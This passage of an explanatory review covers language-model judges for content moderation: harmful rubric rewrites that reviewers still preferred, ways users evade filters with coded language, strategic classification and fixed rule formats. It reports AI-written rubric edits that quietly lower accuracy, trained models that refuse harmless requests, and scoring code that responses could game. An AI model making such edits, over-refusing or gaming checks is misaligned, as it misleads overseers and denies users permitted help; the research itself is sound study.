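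Opus made the opposite mistake with checklists that had already been improved using labelled reports. In nearly all of them, it deleted an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, calling it vague. That question had let the judge catch omissions that nobody had thought to list. After the deletion, the share of these omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

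A test against labelled reports stopped most of this damage, rejecting every revision in nine of ten series. In the tenth, a revision by Claude Sonnet changed no verdict on the labelled reports, so the test accepted it. But on other systems, the revision reduced the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. The test missed this because each system had its own checklist, and none of the labelled reports used the checklists that went wrong.

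The same thing happened with a single checklist for judging whether summaries were accurate. One fewer good summary passed in the test, and the revision was still accepted. On new items, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% before the revisions to 58.8%.

The mix of items in a benchmark can also hide the problem. One of the checklists passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 52% on a balanced set but 89% on one where nine out of ten reports were flawed. Similarly, a platform whose golden set is mostly violations could approve a policy that removes nearly everything. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately.

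### Reviewers, other judges and trained models

Reviewers did not detect the harm by reading the edited rubrics. Ding and colleagues ran blind comparisons between the original rubrics and the deliberately harmful ones, with 30 evaluations per reviewer in each setting. Two AI models consistently preferred the edited versions, and human reviewers also favoured them. One of the AI reviewers, DeepSeek-V3, had written the edits, so its preference is weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that poor rubrics can't explain the drift. A safer conclusion is that reviewers can prefer a rubric that performs worse on the target data.

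The effect carried over to other judges. When the researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 the harmful rubrics they had developed with Qwen3-14B, target accuracy fell by between 2 and 22 points in all eight combinations of judge and dataset. They repeated the experiment with rubrics developed on a smaller Gemma model and describe the harmlessness results as mixed, because the gap between benchmark and target accuracy sometimes narrowed. But target accuracy fell in all twelve combinations there too.

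When Weng and colleagues tested equivalent rewordings, two judges seldom changed their verdicts on the same items. A loss of accuracy shared by several judges suggests instead that the edits changed what the rubrics required and that the judges followed the new requirements. However, Ding and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the same pairs flipped for each judge.

Models trained on the resulting labels also did worse. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of answers per dataset under the original rubric and again under a harmful one, and in each case the researchers trained small models to prefer the answers Qwen had chosen. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' answers. The Llama 3 models trained on the harmful rubric's labels won 40% to 43% of comparisons for helpfulness and 24% to 42% for harmlessness, where 50% would mean the rubric had made no difference. Two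 separate scoring models also gave higher scores to the models trained under the original rubric.

This happened even when the training and test data both came from the benchmark, where the judge was slightly more accurate under the harmful rubric. Models can learn different behaviour from two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes. If the mistakes in one set mostly favour short answers, a model trained on it will learn to give short answers. In the paper's examples, one trained model gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have helped, and another refused harmless requests.

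*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, states that replacing the rubric afterwards cannot reverse this. Ding and colleagues did not test whether further training on better labels would reverse it.

### Three possible safeguards

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards against the harmful rubrics. The table shows how many percentage points of target accuracy Qwen3-14B still lost compared with the original rubric. In the voting column, a panel of three judges gave the verdict.

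| Target data | No safeguard | Example cases | Voting | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

For the first safeguard, the researchers added two or four example cases with correct verdicts to the judge's prompt. None of the examples came from the target data. Even the better of the two results, shown in the table, is hardly an improvement. For Gemma on real-world questions, adding examples made the loss larger.

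Voting among Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, all using the same edited rubric, recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This may overstate the recovery, because the comparison is with Qwen alone under the original rubric. A panel might have beaten Qwen under that rubric too, in which case part of the recovery is unrelated to the edit.

A panel can correct mistakes that its members make independently, but here all three read the same altered instructions. Judges also share preferences that can differ from those of humans. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as humans did, but their agreement with humans was only 58% to 66% as high. Combining judges moved the scores towards the judges' shared view, not the human one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026)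 also found that judges can agree closely under a rubric that is easy to exploit.

The third safeguard required a rubric to also keep its accuracy on a second benchmark. This worked best in three of the four settings. On SafeRLHF, Gemma even did slightly better with the rubric chosen this way than with the original.

Adding a second benchmark did not reduce the harm on RMB. The same harmful rubric passed both tests, and accuracy on RMB still fell by the full 27.9 points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is not far above chance. Accuracy on the second benchmark rose from 86.9% to 89.2%. The edited rubric ranks a bare refusal of a harmful request above a refusal that explains itself. It may have passed because the two benchmarks contain few pairs in which both answers refuse, so they hardly test that preference. A second benchmark helps only if it includes the kind of case that the edit affects.

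### Whether these edits are rewordings

The full rubrics in the appendix don't support Ding and colleagues' description of the edits as "criterion-preserving", which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* repeats. Under the original helpfulness rubric, the judge should consider depth, creativity and level of detail, and not let length influence the verdict. The harmful version for creative writing is still about helpfulness, but it drops all three qualities from its criteria, penalises context that the user didn't ask for and favours the more concise answer in close calls.

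In one example, a user asked how a startup founder might introduce themselves at a party. One answer gave a single introduction, and the other gave two versions with some commentary. Under the original rubric, the judge chose the second answer, which matched the human label. Under the edited rubric, it chose the first, which is correct under the new text. This change of verdict shows steerability, which many judges lacked when a platform changed its rules on purpose. The edit would probably have failed the six-part check that Weng and colleagues used for equivalent rewordings.

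A random draft in the appendix has the opposite slant. It calls for depth and useful additional information, omits the warning about length and adds safety as a criterion. It also changes the rule, though no one wrote it to cause harm.

This helps to explain why the reviewers approved. The AI reviewers were asked which rubric was better designed, not whether the two would lead to the same verdicts, and a sensible person may well prefer a rubric that values directness. A reviewer could have spotted the new tie-break by comparing the rubrics clause by clause, but this would have been laborious because the edits turned one paragraph into about a page.

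To measure how many verdicts a changed clause will affect, a platform needs labelled items of the kind the clause covers, with labels that reflect the rule it now wants. If it has decided to favour short answers, agreement with the old labels should fall, and a test that requires the old level of agreement will block the change. If it only meant to tidy the text, the reviewer can start with the deleted words. At the writers' forum, asking what "writing" covers that "stories" doesn't would have led the reviewer to the poetry board.

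## How platform users exploit the wording of rules

Most people on a platform can't edit its policy, but they can read it, or infer it from what the platform removes, and word their posts accordingly. At the writers' forum, a few members could agree to use a harmless word as an insult. Another could disguise an insult as harsh criticism of somebody's story, which the policy allows. If the forum banned only repeated insults, a member could insult each person once without breaking the rule. Members who want a different rule could file reports and appeals until the moderators change it.

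Each tactic needs a different response. A judge that misses the coded insult has misinterpreted the post, and better information might help. The member who insults everyone once has obeyed the rule, so "no violation" is the correct verdict and only a new rule will change it. The verdict on an insult presented as criticism depends on what the exception covers, which is the same interpretation problem that vague rules raise. Reports and appeals put pressure on the people who write and apply the policy, without changing the post.

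Researchers have studied coded language far more than the other tactics, and mostly on platforms whose filters were probably simpler than today's judges.

### Coded language on TikTok

"Algospeak" is the practice of respelling or replacing words to get past automated moderation. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) searched TikTok for 70 known coded terms, contacted 198 creators who used them and interviewed 19 in June and July 2022. The creators made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and comedy, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

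Nine of the creators had learned by trial and error which subjects were risky, while only four had studied TikTok's published guidelines. Sixteen had concluded that the system searched written text for keywords. They were therefore adapting to a rule they had inferred, which might differ from both the published rule and the one TikTok applied. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment" and had the video removed for harassment. The video stayed up when the word was partly censored.

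For creators like this one, coded language makes up for a filter that ignores context. The interviews can't show how common such harmless uses are, because the team excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism when recruiting participants. But other work also describes people disguising ordinary words. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that some users worry about words such as "lesbian" and "dead". Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor who studies coded language, called it "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois. She said TikTok's moderation falls hardest on people who are already marginalised.

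Communities that promote eating disorders use coded language to protect rule-breaking content from moderation. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), bans on particular words contribute to a cycle in which users coin replacements and turn to images and sounds that text filters do not check. What counts as promoting an eating disorder changes quickly, so a list of signs soon goes out of date.

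Some coded posts probably stay online because nobody reported them, so their survival doesn't show that the code fooled anyone. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) traced far-right use of popular sounds on TikTok and found that few of the videos and accounts disappeared, even where the hate was explicit in the audio or text. The study connects this with TikTok's heavy reliance on users to report violations.

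A judge that reads the whole post should make fewer mistakes like the one about harassment. Palla and colleagues write that even the language models that preceded today's chatbots detected coded language better than keyword filters did. Users can still adapt to a judge like this. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested seven language models on 700 disguised versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19, and found that heavier disguise generally made a message harder both to detect and to understand. If that holds for people too, it limits how far evasion can go, since a message that few readers understand has little reach. But the researchers measured understanding by asking models, not people, to reconstruct the altered words. Their detection prompt also relied on the models' general knowledge instead of a platform's written policy.

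There is very little published evidence on how users behave once they know a language model is reading their posts. The TikTok interviews took place before platforms began widely giving policies to language models, and laboratory tests such as this one don't include users who learn from a removal and try again.

### Explaining new slang to a judge

A model learns most of its vocabulary in training, so it may not recognize slang that appears later. A platform could retrain the model, but adding an explanation to the prompt is quicker. Alloula and colleagues tested such explanations with NovelPrompts, a set of 194 English requests to a chatbot, each involving a word, meaning or event from after July 2024. Human annotators wrote each request so that judging it requires knowing the new term, and added a few sentences explaining the term. Under the base policy, 61 of the requests are unsafe and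 133 are safe.

The 13 judges assessed each request with no explanation, with the right one, and with one from a different request. The policy stayed the same. The right explanation raised the F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. It raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS by 0.09 and slightly lowered that of Alibaba's Qwen3. With explanations, some cheaper models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The wrong explanations made little difference, so the judges were not just reacting to extra text.

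The average gain is modest for a test designed to be impossible without the explanation, partly because some judges did fairly well without it, with F1 scores of up to 67%. The terms may have appeared in their training data, or the judges may have inferred the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Most verdicts also stayed the same whatever information the judges received. Verdicts changed more often when the request contained rare words, which fits the idea that an explanation has the most effect where the model has learned least.

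Slang that gives an ordinary word a new meaning could be harder to explain, because the judge already associates the word with its usual meaning. Many judges changed their verdicts on some requests made up of common words, but none did on others. One request where no verdict changed involved harmless sports slang, though, and the judges may have correctly called it safe from the start.

Explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests that the same researchers used to test policy changes, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. A glossary therefore seems most useful for new terms. Someone first has to notice a new term and describe it correctly, a step the experiment skipped by supplying an accurate note for every request. A platform that builds its glossary from user reports also gives users a way to influence verdicts. If enough people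 report that an innocent word is a code, the judge may start removing innocent posts. Alloula and colleagues warn more generally that a judge that adapts easily is also more vulnerable to false information.

### When a change is worth making

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse this kind of adaptation as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts an item (+1) or rejects it (−1). The Contestant sees the classifier and may change the item from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*. The Contestant's payoff is:

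$$f(x') - c(x,x')$$

Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises the first term of the Contestant's payoff from −1 to +1, so the Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict to match the correct label for the *original* item, so it has to choose a classifier that accounts for the Contestant's response.

Suppose the writers' forum wants to remove adverts. It notices that adverts contain at least four links and other posts at most three, so it bans posts with more than three links. Deleting a link reduces any member's benefit from a post by 0.5, through lost sales or usefulness. The table compares this limit with a complete ban on links, using these invented numbers.

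| Original post | Cost of cutting to three links | Result with a limit of three | Cost of cutting to none | Result with a ban on links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 links | 0 | stays up unchanged | 1.0 | stays up without links |
| Ordinary, 3 links | 0 | stays up unchanged | 1.5 | stays up without links |
| Advert, 4 links | 0.5 | stays up with 3 links | 2.0 | removed |
| Advert, 6 links | 1.5 | stays up with 3 links | 3.0 | removed |
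| Advert, 8 links | 2.5 | removed | 4.0 | removed |

The obvious limit lets through every advert with four to six links, because advertisers find it worthwhile to trim the links to meet it. The complete ban sorts every post correctly, because ordinary members delete their links and stay, while advertisers would lose too much by doing the same. But ordinary members then lose their links because of a problem they did not cause. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection to the whole approach, arguing that stricter decision boundaries benefit the institution but harm other people.

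The complete ban also works only because the forum knows the cost and everyone faces the same one. A professional advertiser who loses just 0.2 per link would lose 0.8 by removing all four links from an advert, and the advert would stay up. Hardt and colleagues prove that a near-optimal classifier can be computed efficiently when costs have a simple form. They do here, because each version of a post has its own value and the cost of a change is the difference between the two. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Rewording a sentence has no obvious cost per word, and a chatbot that rewrites posts in seconds reduces the cost of many changes to almost nothing.

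The researchers also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing different features of a review. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is a large loss because the link is the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when these estimates were somewhat wrong and spammers gamed the system only a little.

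The model treats every change as an attempt to hide what the item originally was. That fits the trimmed advert and the coded insult, but not the member who deletes an insult because the rule forbids it. This member also changes a post to get it accepted, but removing the insult is what the rule is meant to achieve.

Unlike a platform that uses a language model judge, the Jury publishes its classifier, so the Contestant knows in advance what will pass. A platform that publishes its policy reveals only part of the classifier's input, and the verdict also depends on the model. Users could therefore read the rules closely and still predict the verdict wrongly. They could also learn a good deal without reading the rules, by posting and watching which posts disappear, as the TikTok creators did.

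### Whether secrecy helps

Neumann and colleagues noted that some volunteer moderators would rather keep their prompts secret to prevent users from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions, but they accept that some tasks may require it.

Keeping a classifier secret can even increase its errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a classifier that users can't see minus the error of one they can, when both are designed to anticipate gaming. The paper gives a condition under which this price is above zero, which makes publishing the better policy. Users who can't see the classifier have to guess how it works, so the designer has to predict their guesses as well as their responses.

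In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), users can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In this model, hiding the classifier multiplies the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting of past classifiers. With γ at 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The bound is for the worst case, so actual mistakes may rise by much less. Both papers study classifiers with precise mathematical definitions, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to an AI judge whose verdicts even its operator can't fully predict.

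The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, says secrecy about moderation is unfair. It argues that content moderation is the only major field where people accept the excuse "if I told you how it worked, it would stop working". For creators whose income depends on a platform, the group compares this to a boss who won't describe the job in case the employee pretends to be good at it. Lenders also keep credit-scoring methods secret to prevent gaming, so moderation isn't quite the only such field. But the argument is strong where people lose income through verdicts they can't predict. The TikTok interviews suggest that secrecy also leads creators who don't know the rule to censor words it may never have covered.

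### Precise rules and broad standards

A platform that publishes its policy still has to decide how precise to make it. The forum could ban posts with more than three links, which lawyers would call a rule, or ban advertising, which they would call a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from a standard, whose content a court or official decides afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it means for them.

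Kaplow separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. The limit of three links is a very simple rule that wrongly removes a list of ten free writing guides and wrongly permits an advert with one link. If the forum added exceptions for free material and conditions for single links, it would still have a rule, only a more complicated one. The added detail would reduce these errors, but each new exception would give users another phrase to rely on.

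Platforms once needed trained staff to apply a standard such as "no advertising" to each post, but a language model judge can now do it in seconds. Members still have to guess what the judge will count as advertising. Judges often disagree with one another about broad principles, as the experiments on vague rules showed, so even a careful member may guess wrong. The forum could let members test a draft post on the judge before publishing it. That would help honest members, but it would also let advertisers try as many wordings as they like without penalty.

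The usual argument for broad standards is that they are harder to get around than precise rules, because users can't edit a post to fall just inside a limit that isn't stated. This is plausible for language model judges too, but there is little direct evidence. A convincing test would have the same users try to get past the same judge under a precise rule and under a broad standard, and would count both successful evasions and innocent posts wrongly judged to be violations.

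European law limits how vague or secretive platforms can be about their rules. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers the terms that restrict what users may post. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must publish these terms in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language", along with information about algorithmic decisions and human review. They must also tell users about significant changes and apply the terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* argues that Article 14 could, in principle, bring fundamental rights such as freedom of expression into disputes between users and platforms.

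The requirement for unambiguous language favours rules over standards, although a short ban on advertising could also count as plain and clear. It is less obvious how the article applies to the text that a judge receives. If an engineer restructures that text but leaves the public terms unchanged, users may not be told, even though some verdicts may change. The quoted provisions don't settle whether such an edit is a significant change to the terms.

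### Reports, appeals and consultations

Some users try to change what the platform enforces. Twelve of the 19 TikTok creators interviewed suspected other people of reporting videos that broke no rule, and one suspected they did it "out of spite". These suspicions were not checked against TikTok's records. Organised groups can also take part in public consultations on rules, and when members of the public helped draft a chatbot constitution, some of the proposals looked unserious or harmful.

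The Digital Services Act protects the right to report and appeal while trying to limit abuse. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a report should explain why the content is illegal and, to avoid misuse, identify who is reporting it, except in cases of child sexual abuse. Approved organisations whose reports get priority can have that status suspended if they abuse it. A user whose post is removed should receive the reasons and have at least six months to complain, without having to cite a particular legal provision. If the decision was automated, a human should review the complaint.

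Detailed reasons also help people who want to get around a rule, because they reveal which part of a post led to its removal. The recitals exempt platforms from giving a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content that someone spreads in bulk by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. The forum could likewise explain its verdicts to ordinary members but not to automated advertisers, if it can tell them apart.

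Appeals could have a longer-lasting effect if a platform uses them to revise its policy. Suppose the forum adds every successful appeal to the labelled examples it uses to test new wordings. Members who appeal often will then be overrepresented in the test, and the forum may approve a wording because it suits them. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for language model judges. The forum could compare the appeals with a random sample of posts, labelled by people who don't know which ones led to an appeal.

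## Replacing free text with fixed rules or past cases

A judge that receives a policy as prose has to interpret it again for every post, so rewording the policy can change the interpretation. One alternative is to interpret the policy once, store the result and use it for every decision. Another is to leave the policy out of the prompt and compare each post with past decisions. Either can make verdicts more repeatable, but somebody still has to interpret the policy and may get it wrong.

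### A rubric converted once

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that scores essays and other short texts from a stored version of the rubric. A language model first converts the rubric into a bundle:

$$\mathcal{B}=(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{C},\mathcal{S},\mathcal{E},h)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ lists the qualities to score, such as organisation, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a checklist of about 20 items. $\mathcal{S}$ describes the boundaries between scores, and $\mathcal{E}$ specifies what evidence each item needs. The last part, *h*, is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the stored bundle. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so anyone can check whether the judge used the same bundle for two essays.

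The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text as evidence. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the sentence the judge cited. If the five items on organisation get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the essay has 6 of 10 points, which is a 4 on a scale from one to six. Criteria such as tone have no single sentence to quote, so the judge gives an overall statement with some representative passages. For the most subjective criteria, it can lower its confidence or mark the text for human review.

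The final step corrects for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 200 human-scored texts for each task and used it to align the judge's scores with the human scale.

They measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which works like the kappa statistics described earlier but penalises large differences in score more than small ones. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini. "Calibrated" means a judge giving one overall score received the same final correction as RULERS.

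| Texts | One overall score | The same, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without the stored bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

RULERS had the best agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset. All four judges are old models, and none of the tasks is content moderation.

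Storing the bundle accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without it, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in all four comparisons, though the standard errors are too large for any single drop to be convincing. Leaving out the step that matches the judge's scores to the human distribution lowered agreement at least as much on every dataset.

Hong and colleagues also tested RULERS with paraphrased rubrics and with the score levels in reverse order. They report that its agreement with human raters stayed "relatively stable", while agreement tended to shift more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. This comparison uses overall agreement, which can hide changes to individual scores, as averages did in Spotify's playlist experiment.

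### Yes-or-no questions and code

A checklist can be stricter than the one in RULERS. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* uses the term "atomic" for a criterion reduced to a single yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides whether something is present, not how much of it there is. This should make verdicts more stable, since rewording changed ratings on a five-point scale more than it changed choices between two options.

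Splitting a rubric into questions does not by itself make the judge more accurate. CheckEval, one of the methods that Hong and colleagues compared with RULERS, turns criteria into checklist questions and adds up the answers. It agreed with human raters better than a single overall score did in nine of 16 comparisons, but it did worse with all four judges on the essays by learners of English. The rule for combining the answers also matters. When cloud security reports had to pass every question, adding a few questions made nearly all the correct reports fail.

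*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removes the AI judge from individual decisions. A language model converts each criterion into a Python scoring function, which ordinary software then runs on every text. The function can include branches and penalties. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, it can reward an answer that suggests other drugs and penalise one that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. Rerunning the function on the same text always gives the same score.

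The test measured how often the functions picked the better of two responses. Three language models each wrote functions with three different sets of text-processing tools, which gave nine versions for each benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Health answers | Arguments | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 comparing responses directly | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen3-30B applying written criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 |
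| Best of nine code versions | 53 | 91 | 75 |
| Worst of nine code versions | 40 | 67 | 58 |

The best versions scored well on arguments and helpfulness, but Dhole and colleagues identified them after seeing the results. A platform that generated only one version could get results much closer to the bottom row. On health answers, even the best version was barely better than chance. The functions have a clearer advantage in speed. The fastest took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 1.7 seconds for the model applying written criteria.

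The generated code also contained mistakes, such as a function that declared a maximum score of 20 although its parts added up to 19. Dhole and colleagues warn that explicit code may be easy to game, because a system that writes responses could learn to trigger the checks without meeting the criterion. Code is best suited to criteria that a program can check by counting, such as the writers' forum's limit of three links. To recognise an insult, it would need a word list or some other rough substitute for understanding the post.

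### The forum's policy in a fixed form

A less drastic option is to keep the policy as text but give it a standard structure. The guide that OpenAI wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which publishes open-source moderation tools, recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It recommends four to six short examples of borderline content, some that violate the policy and some that don't. It also advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Each rule can have a code so the model can name the rule it applied.

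The guide suggests an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt caused "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. OpenAI bases its length advice on early testing. It gives no figures for the effect of any recommendation, so platforms would need to test the recommendations themselves.

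The forum's original policy forbids members to insult one another, with an exception for harsh criticism of their writing. With some of this advice, it could become a canonical rule set like this one:

> **Rule F1.** Answer these questions about each remark in the post.
>
> Q1. Does the remark insult a person?
>
> Q2. Is that person another member?
>
> Q3. Is the remark only harsh criticism of that member's writing?
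>
> Quote the words that support each "yes". If an answer is unclear, send the post to a moderator.

Software then combines the answers:

$$\text{violation} = Q_1 \wedge Q_2 \wedge \neg Q_3$$

The symbols mean that a remark is a violation if the first two answers are "yes" and the third is "no". "You are an idiot" is therefore a violation. For "Your second chapter is dull and the ending makes no sense", the answer to Q1 should be "no". Even if the judge takes the remark as an insult, the answer to Q3 should be "yes", so it is still not a violation. "Only a lazy writer would end a story like this" remains ambiguous, but the form shows that Q3 is the difficult question.

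The next table shows which edits can still change a verdict if the platform stores these questions, or code that replaces them, and nobody converts the policy again.

| Edit | Prose policy in the prompt | Stored questions | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy changes from active to passive | possible | no effect | no effect |
| Published policy puts the exception first | possible | no effect | no effect |
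| Published policy gains a version number | possible | no effect | no effect |
| A stored question gains a synonym | does not apply | possible | does not apply |

Moving an exception is often the most disruptive of the equivalent rewordings, but it can't matter here because the formula gives the same result whatever order its conditions are in. If the judge answers all three questions in one prompt, though, the order of the questions might still affect its answers. Separate prompts would avoid this but require more calls to the model.

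The platform also has to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. The scoring prompt that Hong and colleagues published includes the bundle's hash, which contains no information about the essay. Since version numbers and review dates alone flipped some verdicts in the experiments on agent logs, it would be safer to record the hash in a log and not show it to the judge.

Stored questions don't remove rerun noise, because a language model still answers them. They also stop real rule changes from taking effect. If the forum edits its published policy to ban harsh criticism, the judge will go on allowing it until somebody updates Q3.

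### The conversion depends on wording too

Converting a policy once fixes one interpretation of it, and another conversion might have fixed a different one. Hong and colleagues converted each of their four rubrics into a checklist three times without rewording the rubric. Every checklist had 20 items, almost all of them supported by the rubric, but the checklists differed in the evidence they required. In the checklists for summaries, the number of items that needed a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The converted policy stays stable because the platform reuses it, since the model could produce a different one if it converted the policy again.

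Rewording the source adds to this variation. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this with access-control policies, which state who may do what with which records, for example that hospital staff may not edit a patient's identification number. Text2NGAC uses several language models to turn such sentences into formal rules that software can enforce. It correctly converted between 97.3% and 99.6% of sentences in the original wording of four collections of policy documents.

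To test other wordings, Habib and colleagues took 40 sentences from each of three collections and had a language model paraphrase them. A second model discarded ten paraphrases that had changed the meaning. When the researchers required the output to match the expected rule exactly, a single model's accuracy dropped by 36 to 50 percentage points. Much of that drop came from the scoring, because if a paraphrase said "submit" where the original said "send", the rule also contained "submit" and the program marked the rule wrong.

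The researchers therefore rescored the rules, accepting synonyms and different names for the same thing. The table shows the percentage of rules that were correct under this more lenient standard, and the change in percentage points.

| System and documents | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, hospital records | 80.6 | 61.1 | −19.4 (−33.3 to −8.3) |
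| One model, conference management | 92.1 | 73.7 | −18.4 (−34.2 to −5.3) |
| One model, course registration | 66.7 | 52.8 | −13.9 (−30.6 to +2.8) |
| Full system, conference management | 50.0 | 42.1 | −7.9 (−21.1 to +5.3) |

For a single model, the drop on the first two collections is too large to blame on chance. The full system's result is compatible with no drop or with one of about 20 points. In this test, the full system got only half of the original sentences right, compared with 98.1% in the main evaluation, which used earlier versions of the models. Habib and colleagues therefore treat only the differences between wordings as comparable. People did not check the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the rule.

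Access rules have a simple structure of person, action and record. Content policies are probably harder to convert, because words like "insult" have no agreed formal equivalent.

Software can catch some conversion errors. In one hospital example, a sentence required staff to enter a patient's identification number "and then enter or edit demographic information". The model misread this as permission to edit the identification number. An automatic check for contradictions found the mistake because another sentence forbade editing that number.

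The checks were much worse at finding rules that were well formed but too broad. Habib and colleagues deliberately replaced specific records with the larger category they belonged to, such as a patient's identification number with the patient's whole file. The checks detected only 11 of 120 such changes. A simple comparison with the source sentence found 114, but also flagged 2% to 5% of the correct rules for review. The forum would make the same mistake if it converted "one another's writing" into "anything another member has posted", which would also protect abuse of a member's replies in an argument. The questions and the formula would still look fine, so a reviewer has to compare them with the original policy.

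Rewriting the policy to reduce disagreement before converting it could make the result more predictable, but it can also change what the rule requires, as happened with the torture rule.

### What software can check exactly

Some rules need no interpretation once someone has written them down. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove which rules a program can enforce without error. They treat a policy as a set *B* of forbidden texts and call a guard exact if it blocks every text in *B* and lets every other text through. If the system under inspection can produce any finite text, then:

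$$\text{an exact guard exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text belongs to it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition because a program can scan the text once and find every match. The list can take some context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word immediately follows it.

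Rules about what a text means or does can fail the condition. Suppose a policy forbids code that deletes a user's files. For any harmless program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and deletes the files if *P* ever finishes. To judge the new program correctly, a guard would have to work out whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no guard can be exact for this policy. Amer and colleagues apply related arguments to rules against false statements in arithmetic and against messages that would lead a perfectly obedient recipient to do harm. Under such a policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

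The theorem matters less for a forum than it may seem to. A guard with infinitely many possible errors could still be accurate enough to use, because the theorem doesn't establish how often a guard will be wrong on the posts people actually write. If posts have a maximum length, the set of possible posts is finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, although this doesn't provide a way to build it. The theorem also assumes that the policy specifies exactly which texts are forbidden. "Members must not insult other members" doesn't do that, since people disagree about what counts as an insult.

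The forum could instead ban the word "idiot", a rule that software can enforce exactly. The software would then leave up every insult that doesn't contain the word and remove a short story in which a character uses it, much as TikTok's system removed an educational video that spelled out "harassment". For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are tolerable, under what conditions of use and against what kind of adversary.

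They also point out that monitoring actions can be easier than judging text. If software can check and block every action before an AI agent takes it, it can exactly enforce a ban on particular actions, such as deleting tests. But the rubric described earlier allowed deletion when the user had asked for it, and deciding whether a user's message amounts to such a request still takes interpretation.

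### Deciding by precedent

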